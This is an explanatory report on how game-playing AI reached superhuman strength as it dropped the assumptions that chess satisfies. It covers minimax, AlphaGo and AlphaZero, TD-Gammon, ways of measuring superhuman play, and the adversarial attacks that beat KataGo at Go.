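# Game assumptions that superhuman AI has dropped, from chess to Diplomacy

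## What chess assumes, and how the first superhuman programs used it

Game-playing programs are among the oldest work in artificial intelligence. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program, Turochamp, in 1948 (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved its judgement of positions by playing against itself. Games suited researchers because results are hard to dispute and programs can be measured against strong human players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the great Go players.

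Chess is unusually convenient for a program. Both players see the whole board, nothing depends on chance, and the players take turns. Whatever helps White hurts Black by the same amount, and a programmer can write down the complete rules. Poker, a car race and a negotiation between seven powers each lack at least one of these conveniences, so a win at chess doesn't show how much a program's success depends on them.

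One way to find out is to move to a game where an assumption is false and see whether programs still win. This report calls removing an assumption in this way a relaxation. An assumption counts as dropped once a program has shown superhuman play without it, which means beating the best available human players by a margin that chance does not explain. It counts as partly dropped if programs have shown only human-level play without it (they score within the range of experienced players but have not been shown to beat the best), or if the designers partly restored the assumption. Otherwise it counts as kept.

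### The five assumptions

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, defines this kind of game starting from a set of states, where a state $s$ includes whose turn it is. Each state has a set of legal actions $A(s)$. A transition function $f(s,a,\xi)$ gives the next state after action $a$ and a random input $\xi$, such as a dice roll, and the reward $r_i(s)$ is what player $i$ receives. The paper then adds determinism and opposed interests as explicit restrictions. The other three assumptions are already present in the notation, or in the program's ability to compute with it.

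Perfect information means that every player sees the whole state of the game and all past moves. The standard formal definition uses information sets, each of which contains all the positions a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. In a game of perfect information, every information set contains exactly one position. Battleship breaks only this assumption, since the players take turns and nothing is random, but neither can see the other's fleet. Fog of War chess is an even cleaner example because it is chess in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to.

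Determinism means that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, so $\xi$ drops out and $f(s,a,\xi)=f(s,a)$. Backgammon is not deterministic because it uses dice, but both players see every roll, so they always know the current state even though they can't predict the next one. Card games tend to make chance harder to separate from hidden information, because shuffling the deck introduces both.

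The assumption about turns is that exactly one player chooses in each state, from a list of separate moves, and that the game pauses until that player has chosen. In Pong, the early video game of table tennis, both paddles move at once and the ball keeps moving, though everything is still visible on the screen and one player's point is still the other's loss. The assumption about turns is not fully separate from the one about hidden information. Players who act at the same instant don't know each other's choices, so a theorist can redescribe rock-paper-scissors as a game in which one player moves first in secret. This redescription leaves out a further difficulty of real-time games, where a program has to act before it has finished calculating.

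The assumption that chess has two players with opposed interests also combines two assumptions. The players' interests are opposed when $r_1(s)=-r_2(s)$, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Three-player Chinese checkers drops the assumption of two players. Chess scored with three points for a win and one for a draw, as in some tournaments, drops only the assumption of opposed interests. The players get three points in total from a decisive game but only two from a draw. Both would do better on average by tossing a coin for the win than by agreeing to a draw, so their interests partly overlap and the game is general-sum.

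The rules are known if the program has $A(s)$, $f$ and the scoring in executable form. Together these make a simulator, which can run any number of practice games. This assumption is more about the program than the game, since any game violates it if the programmer doesn't give the program the rules. The closest everyday example is the card game Mao, whose players refuse to explain the rules to newcomers, though Mao also has a shuffled deck and hidden hands. Some later programs had to learn the rules from experience.

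### Minimax on a small tree

A game tree has the current position at its root, one branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and finished games at its ends. If a win counts as $+1$, a draw as $0$ and a loss as $-1$, every position has a definite value under perfect play by both sides. Silver and colleagues write it as a recursion. In a finished game $v^*(s)$ is the result. In any other position

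$$v^*(s)=\max_a\,-v^*(f(s,a)),$$

where each value is from the viewpoint of the player to move. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss. This procedure is called minimax.

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. In the scores below, higher is better for White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
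|---|---|---|
| A | c | +9 |
| A | d | −4 |
| B | e | +1 |
| B | f | +2 |

The calculation leans on each assumption at an identifiable step.

1. White puts the current position at the root. There is a single root because White knows what the position is. This step uses perfect information.
2. White lists A and B, the replies to each, and the positions that follow. This takes known rules.
3. White draws one resulting position for each move. Determinism allows this. With dice, each move would lead to several positions, and White would have to average them by probability.
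4. White lets Black choose after seeing White's move. That is the assumption of turns.
5. White supposes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score for White, so A is worth −4 and B is worth +1. This is where the two opposed players come in.
6. White takes the larger of the two and plays B.

A plain average over the replies would have favoured A, at +2.5 against +1.5, because averaging amounts to assuming that Black moves at random. If Black's interests were not simply the opposite of White's, and Black happened to profit from reply c, A really would be the better move. A single number at the end of each line is enough only because the players' interests are exactly opposed.

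Real games are too large for this. A game with about $b$ legal moves per position that lasts $d$ moves has roughly $b^d$ possible sequences. For chess, $b$ is about 35 and $d$ about 80, so there are around $10^{123}$ sequences. A chess program therefore looks only some number of moves ahead, then applies an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates how good the position is without looking further. Looking ahead like this during play is called search.

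Alpha-beta pruning lets minimax examine fewer positions without changing its answer. Suppose White examines B first and finds it worth +1, then looks at reply d to A and finds −4. Black can now hold A to −4 or lower, so White can skip reply c. If White had looked at c first, it would have had to examine d as well. Pruning skips more positions when good moves are examined early, and much of the skill in writing classical chess programs went into ordering moves.

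As Zhang and Sandholm point out, perfect information also lets a program analyse each new position independently of the rest of the game, without considering how the position arose. With hidden information, the best action in one situation can depend on what the same player would have done in a different one.

### Nash equilibrium and self-play

Rock-paper-scissors has no single best move. A player who always chooses rock loses to paper, and every other fixed choice can be beaten in the same way. The sensible strategy is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time.

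The general idea behind this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) explains why it makes a good target in two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium strategy gives its player the best worst-case guarantee, and that guarantee is the same in every equilibrium of the game. If two players take their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. If a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth one point, always playing rock has an exploitability of one, and choosing among the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. The paper warns that outside two-player zero-sum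 games, the guarantee means less and nobody knows how well equilibrium play would do.

A chess player does not need to randomise. Because both players have perfect information and take turns, playing a minimax move in every position is an equilibrium strategy. A program that came close to this strategy would be hard for anyone to beat, including opponents unlike any it had met.

That helps explain the appeal of self-play, training in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. The copy is always about as strong as the learner, can play indefinitely, and in a zero-sum game benefits from exploiting the learner's mistakes. If a habit survives such training, there is some reason to think it is sound against other opponents too. This doesn't prove it, because nobody can compute the exploitability of a program in a game as large as chess or Go. Self-play also requires millions of games,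 so it needs a simulator.

### Deep Blue

The programs that used these ideas took very different amounts of compute, engineering and time. Compute means the hardware and how long it ran, both in training and during play. Engineering means the human work and knowledge that went into one particular game. Time means the number of years people had been trying, which for chess was 49, from Turochamp to Deep Blue.

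Deep Blue used alpha-beta search on a very large scale. It beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, a year after losing to him in Philadelphia. The 1997 machine had 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors and examined 200 million positions a second on average. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which would total about a billion for the whole machine. Much of the gap presumably arose because it was hard to keep hundreds of chips busy on useful parts of a single tree. Hsu also expected that a redesigned chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

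People built the chess knowledge into these programs by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a later program of the same family, Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016, and notes that Deep Blue's design was very similar, though important details differ. Stockfish scored a position by adding up a long list of weighted features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The score was reliable only in quiet positions, so a small extra search first played out any pending captures. Other rules decided which lines to search more deeply, and some of them encoded facts about chess that are false in other games. Stockfish also used a book of openings, and tables of exact solutions for endings with six pieces or fewer and some with seven.

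None of this carried over to another game without someone doing the work again. Deep Blue could not play Go.

### AlphaGo

Go breaks none of the five assumptions. Two players take turns placing stones on a board both can see, without dice, under rules shorter than those of chess. Superhuman play came 19 years later than in chess, so breaking these assumptions cannot be the only thing that makes a game hard. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves, or roughly $10^{360}$ sequences, and alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function had never worked well there. When a program struggles at a game that does break an assumption, the game's size may be as much the cause as the missing assumption.

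AlphaGo replaced the handwritten evaluation with neural networks, which Silver and colleagues trained in three stages. They first trained a policy, a network that gives each possible move a probability, to predict the moves of strong amateurs. It learned from about 29 million positions in 160,000 online games and reached 57% accuracy after about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). A day of self-play on 50 GPUs then produced a stronger policy, which won more than 80% of its games against the first. Finally, the team spent a week training a value network to predict the winner from a given position.

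In this last stage, a value network trained on complete human games memorised their results, because successive positions in one game are nearly identical and share a single result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million new positions by self-play, each from a different game, and training on these gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This was possible only because AlphaGo had a simulator and could play 30 million games to use one position from each.

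During play, AlphaGo's networks guided a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of positions from thousands of simulated lines of play. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest $Q+u$, where $Q$ is the average result so far of simulations through that move. The bonus $u$ is larger for moves the policy favours and shrinks as the search visits them. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of finishing the game using a fast imitation policy, and passed the average back up the tree. After all the simulations, it played the move it had visited most.

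AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. An improved version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017, and also defeated Ke Jie, then the world number one, according to DeepMind (2017).

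### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo had learned from human games, and it was unclear how much of its strength came from them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which used no human games. It began with random moves and a single network that produced both move probabilities and a value for the position. In each position of a self-play game, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the team trained the network to imitate the search, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), while the older version used 48. For comparison, the team trained an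 identical network on human games. That network predicted professional moves more accurately, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted result $v$ and the actual result $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the search's probabilities $\pi$, and the third keeps the parameters small. Because the game is zero-sum, reversing the sign of one player's $z$ gives the other player's result.

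AlphaZero also dropped two assumptions that hold in Go but not in chess. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its data eightfold by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. It had also assumed that every game has a winner, but chess games can end in a draw.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported AlphaZero's final results in December 2018. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The program used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games, and a single TPU would have needed about five years to generate those for chess. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as it used in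 the computer chess championship. AlphaZero had won 28 games and lost none in an earlier 100-game match, but that match was played at a fixed one minute per move. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. It played no human champion in these tests, so its claim to superhuman chess rests on beating Stockfish, which was already far stronger than people.

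AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggest in the 2017 version that AlphaZero could manage with fewer partly because the two kinds of search treat errors differently. Minimax carries the most extreme estimate up to the root, and when a neural network makes the estimates, the most extreme one may well be a mistake. MCTS averages many estimates, so errors tend to cancel. It avoids the naive average in the small tree above because its simulations return more and more often to the stronger replies. If 95 visits out of 100 go to Black's reply d, move A averages −3.35, close to its minimax value of −4.

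The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero's architecture a form of general learning, but one limited to three games, and notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. All three games also satisfy all five assumptions. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, and they list the knowledge someone would have to replace before it could learn another game with alternating moves.

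Perfect knowledge of the rules comes first on that list. The search uses the rules to work out the position after each simulated move and to score any simulated game that reaches its end. A test in the same paper gives some idea of how much this helped during play. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching, it was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui.

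## What counts as superhuman play

Researchers may call a program superhuman based on a high rating on a public server, a match against a champion, a bound on how much the program can lose, or the failure of everyone who has tried to beat it. A program can meet one of these standards and fail another badly.

A ladder rating summarizes results against whoever plays on the server. It usually rests on many games, but few are against the best players. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players but ranked only third, according to the discussion under sanxiyn (2022), *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*.

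A match against a top player tests the program against the right opponent, but over few games, and the human often has little experience of the program's style. The previous section defines superhuman by this standard, with a statistical condition added.

A strategy has low exploitability if even the best opponent can't win much against it. It doesn't have to win. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but beats nobody in the long run. In a large game, researchers can only train an opponent to attack the program and measure how much it wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that this gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

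The most demanding test is to beat every opponent, including one who has studied the program and practised against a copy of it. A perfect opponent would at least break even, so in practice "every opponent" has to mean every person or program that has actually played against the one being tested.

### What a 20-game match can prove

Suppose a match ends with 16 wins and 4 losses, the score by which the program Obscuro beat a leading human at Fog of War chess. If the players were really equal and the games independent, the chance of at least 16 wins would be

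$$P(X\ge 16)=\frac{4845+1140+190+20+1}{2^{20}}=\frac{6196}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.006.$$

A program that wins 16 of 20 games is very probably the better player. If it had an even chance of winning each game, it would win 16 or more about once in 170 matches. The chance is 2.1% for 15 or more wins and 5.8% for 14 or more, which is just above the usual 5% threshold.

It is harder to tell how much better the program is. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 45 to 490 points. Short matches also often miss modest advantages. A program that truly wins 60% of its games would win 15 or more out of 20 only about one time in eight.

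By this test, some of the most famous matches are weak evidence on their own. A player equal to Lee Sedol would match or better AlphaGo's 4–1 result against him 19% of the time. Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three, and an equal player would win at least two of three decisive games half the time. Later results are much stronger evidence for both games. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins are far too many to attribute to luck. Wang and colleagues mention another Go program, ELF OpenGo, that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, which an equal player would have about a one in a million chance of doing.

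All these figures measure play against particular opponents under particular conditions. If none of those opponents knows of a weakness in the program, more games against them may never reveal it.

### Why a perfect player can lose

A win rate also means different things in different games. Suppose luck settles a fraction $c$ of games, favouring each player equally often, and skill settles the rest. A player who wins a share $s$ of the games that skill settles has an overall win rate of

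$$w=\frac{c}{2}+(1-c)s.$$

Even a perfect player, with $s=1$, can't win more than $1-c/2$ of its games. If luck decides 40% of games ($c=0.4$), the maximum is 80%, and a program that reaches it has won every game that skill could win. In a game without luck, a program that wins 95% of the time has still lost one game in 20 that better play might have saved. So an 80% win rate in a game with luck can show more skill than 95% in a game without it. This model is a simplification, because luck usually shifts the odds without deciding the game. In poker, averaging out the luck takes a very large number of hands.

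Hidden information can put a ceiling on win rates even without dice or cards, because it can force good players to randomise. One commenter on sanxiyn's post describes rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, "nothing", which loses to the other three. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. It wins every game against a novice who always picks "nothing", but only breaks even against anyone who has learned to avoid that option. Against an opponent who picks "nothing" a tenth of the time, it scores 55%, counting draws as half a win.

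In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a program could score more by guessing its opponent's habits than by playing each move equally often. But any departure from that equal mix gives a better guesser something to exploit, so aiming for a high win rate and aiming for low exploitability can lead to different strategies.

Stratego is somewhat like this. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a reasonably strong player taking big risks could beat a perfect one 10–20% of the time. A Stratego player, sanxiyn, agreed that experts could do this, though novices couldn't. If they are right, DeepNash's 84% win rate may be close to the most any program could achieve against experts.

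### The attack on KataGo

Go involves no luck and no need to randomise, so neither can excuse a program's failures. Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its creator, David Wu, trained it by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, and training its latest networks had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one GPU.

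The team trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, the adversary started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

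The first adversary took only 20 GPU-days to train. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, even if those stones could not survive. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

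Training against this patched version produced a much more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the ordinary version, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

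If each side plays Black and White equally often, equilibrium play breaks even, so a 97% loss rate against the adversary means KataGo's exploitability is close to the maximum. Yet the adversary plays bad Go and loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. A rating system that puts all three on a single scale cannot represent this cycle.

People could copy the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone almost every time. Other players have since used the attack against several strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

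### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that used 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

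In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
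|---|---|---:|---:|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

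In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The other attacks used variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a network trained to defend against one often failed against another. A human expert could carry out several of the attacks on the defended programs.

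The defences did make attacks take more compute. The newly trained attacker's win rate in the table fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little compute. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence in the nine-round experiment, so more efficient ways to generate varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

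The transformer's defeat makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions it misjudges, and in this case a disastrous habit lasted through millions of games.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to attack. On the evidence available in 2026, the best Go programs easily meet the match standard, but none of the tested defences reliably beat an opponent trained against it.

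### The human win of July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game series against KataGo in Seoul by 2 games to 1, receiving a two-stone handicap in every game. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

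Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Shin then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts the value of two stones at about 17 points. According to the same report, Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

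In the second game, Shin protected the head start with a long opening sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. This was ordinary Go, with no ring to capture. Shin began the final game 18.5 points ahead with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). On these figures, KataGo gained roughly 12 points on Shin in the second game and 7 in the third, but lost both games.

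Three games are also a very small sample, since two players who were equal at this handicap would each have a 50% chance of winning the series. The result suggests that two stones is close to a fair handicap for the best human under these time limits, and that KataGo is clearly stronger in an even game. The Korea Times (2021) reported that Lee Sedol had earlier played a similar match against the Korean program HanDol, taking two stones in two of the games and losing the one even game.

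### Nim

A program can also have blind spots when nobody is trying to find them. For *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim satisfies all five assumptions that hold in chess, and mathematicians have known how to play it perfectly since 1901.

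The method is to write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column. The player to move is losing exactly when every column has an even number of ones. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are written 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every column is even, so the opponent is now losing.

Zhou and Riis used starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With five heaps, the value network learned to identify the winning side about 90% of the time. With six heaps its accuracy was a little over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, no better than guessing. The policy network also chose moves almost at random with seven heaps. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than Go.

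Nim is hard for a network to learn because the winner depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. In Nim, covering a single heap can remove all information about who is winning, so a roughly correct reading of the position doesn't help. Early self-play makes this worse because weak players often lose from winning positions, and the network then trains on the wrong answers. Its estimates don't help the search find better moves for the network to imitate.

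Ratings can hide this failure. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position that can arise. If the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the winning first move is to take the whole heap of two. Each turn after that removes one heap, so a program that has memorised this first move will win every game even if it has learned nothing else. If the number of single-counter heaps varied, the program would have to determine whether it was odd or even.

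The experiment used a modest network and at most 100 simulations per move, so it doesn't show that a program with much more compute would fail on seven heaps. The input also matters. *NIM*, an online demonstration hosted by Queen Mary University of London, compares a network given only the current position with one also given the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn how to restore the balance after the opponent's move.

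Queen Mary University of London's summary, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), says the results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go. Search usually makes up for a network's mistakes in those games, though not always. Zhou and Riis give a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding the mate, while a conventional alpha-beta search would normally find such a mate almost at once.

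## Dropping determinism: dice and shuffled cards

Determinism was the first of the five assumptions that strong programs dropped. In 1993, four years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, a backgammon program played almost level with a former world champion. Dice were only a modest obstacle to playing well, and in some ways helped, but they make it much harder to measure how well a program plays.

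### Chance moves

A chance move is a move that no player chooses, with fixed probabilities that everyone knows. In backgammon, the roll of two dice before each turn is a chance move. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) follows the usual practice in game theory and lists chance as an extra player.

Backgammon has chance without hidden information. In Stratego, players set up their armies with the ranks hidden from each other, but the game uses no dice or cards. Poker has both chance and hidden information. A card still in the deck, which nobody has seen, is equivalent to a die that hasn't been rolled yet. A card in an opponent's hand is hidden information because the opponent can act on it and those actions give clues about what it is, whereas a backgammon player's actions give no clues about the next roll.

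A backgammon program can therefore analyse each position on its own, as in chess, and doesn't need to randomise its moves. The only change minimax needs is to average over the possible dice rolls.

### Averaging over the dice

Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, writes the value of a backgammon position as an average over the possible rolls. With the same sign convention as the chess formula, the value of a position $x$ to the player about to roll is

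$$v^*(x)=\sum_d p(d)\,\max_a\,-v^*(f(x,d,a)),$$

where $p(d)$ is the probability of roll $d$. The players still choose the best move for themselves, but only after seeing the roll.

Suppose White can make a safe move worth +0.10 points on average, or a bold move that leaves a lone checker one space from a Black checker. If Black rolls a 1 on either die, Black can hit the lone checker and send it back to the start. Each score below is White's average winnings from that position onward.

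| Black's roll | Probability | If Black hits | If Black doesn't hit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains a 1 | 11/36 | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| Anything else | 25/36 | impossible | +0.40 |

Black will hit whenever possible, so the bold move is worth

$$\tfrac{11}{36}(-0.50)+\tfrac{25}{36}(0.40)=+0.125,$$

and White should play it. If the lone checker were six spaces away, 17 of the 36 rolls could hit it. With the same scores, the bold move would be worth −0.025 and White should play safe. A program that treated the dice as another opponent would assume the worst roll every time and reject the bold move in both cases.

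Averaging also requires a more accurate evaluation function. In chess, the evaluation only has to rank positions in the right order. Here, if the program scored being hit at −0.70 when the true value was −0.50, the order of the outcomes would stay the same, but the bold move would average only +0.064 and the program would wrongly play safe.

The bigger problem is the size of the game tree. Two dice can land in 36 ways, which make 21 distinct rolls: six doubles with probability 1/36 each and 15 other combinations with probability 2/36 each. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives an average of about 20 legal moves per roll, so each turn has roughly 420 continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Without pruning, looking six moves ahead in chess takes about $35^6$, or 1.8 billion, positions. Looking just four moves ahead in backgammon takes about $20\times420^3$,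 or 1.5 billion, even though the player already knows the first roll. Pruning also helps less in backgammon. A chess program can reject a move once it finds one strong reply, but in backgammon a strong reply to one roll changes only one of the 21 terms in the average used to evaluate the move.

### TD-Gammon

A backgammon program can't search deeply, so it depends on evaluating positions well. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher, wrote Neurogammon, which learned from expert games, played at a strong intermediate level, and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself.

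Its method was temporal-difference learning, which trains a network to make each prediction agree with the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and after the next turn gives 45%. The later estimate takes account of one more roll and one more move, so it is probably better, and the method nudges the earlier estimate towards it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction. The rule for changing the network's weights $w$ is

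$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\nabla_w Y_k.$$

$Y_t$ is the prediction at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise prediction $k$. $\lambda$ controls how far back the correction reaches. At $\lambda=0$ it affects only the latest prediction, and at $\lambda=1$ it affects all earlier ones equally. TD-Gammon had four prediction outputs, one for an ordinary win and one for a double-value win by each side.

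The network chose the moves for both players, starting from random weights. Early games could last thousands of moves, while human games take 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. A version with 40 hidden units, given only the raw board, matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's handcrafted features, such as the strength of a blockade, and the result surpassed all earlier programs. The versions that played top humans therefore relied on handcrafted features as well as self-play.

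| Version | Training games | Opponents | Games played | Net points |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0, 1991 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0, 1992 | 800,000 | Several leading players | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1, 1993 | 1.5 million | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 |
| 3.1, 1998 | Over 6 million | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 |

From version 2.0 on, TD-Gammon also looked a move or two ahead. These matches don't establish whether it was superhuman. In 1998 it lost to Davis by 8 points over 100 games, but it lost 32 points on a single misjudged double and was 24 points ahead over the other 99 games. If individual results typically vary by about 2.5 points, the 100-game score is compatible with a player anywhere from 0.6 points a game worse than Davis to 0.4 better.

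Rollouts gave a clearer answer. To compare two moves, a computer plays out the position after each one thousands of times with different dice, and the move with the better average result is rated higher. By rollout estimates, TD-Gammon lost about 0.05 points a game through bad checker moves in the 1998 games, against 0.18 for Davis. A backgammon program plays the rollouts, and it might misjudge the same positions as the program being tested. But Tesauro reports that rollouts by even intermediate programs were reliable for most moves and less reliable for doubling decisions.

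Human experts changed their play because of TD-Gammon. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker to an exposed but valuable point. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers. A few players tried this in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 almost everyone had switched.

### Did the dice help?

Tesauro thought the dice were one reason the training worked. They forced the program to explore, because with dice even a fixed strategy leads to many different positions. They also helped games end. In a deterministic game, two bad players can repeat a cycle forever and never produce a result to learn from. And the dice made the evaluation function easier to learn, since a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess it can turn a win into a loss.

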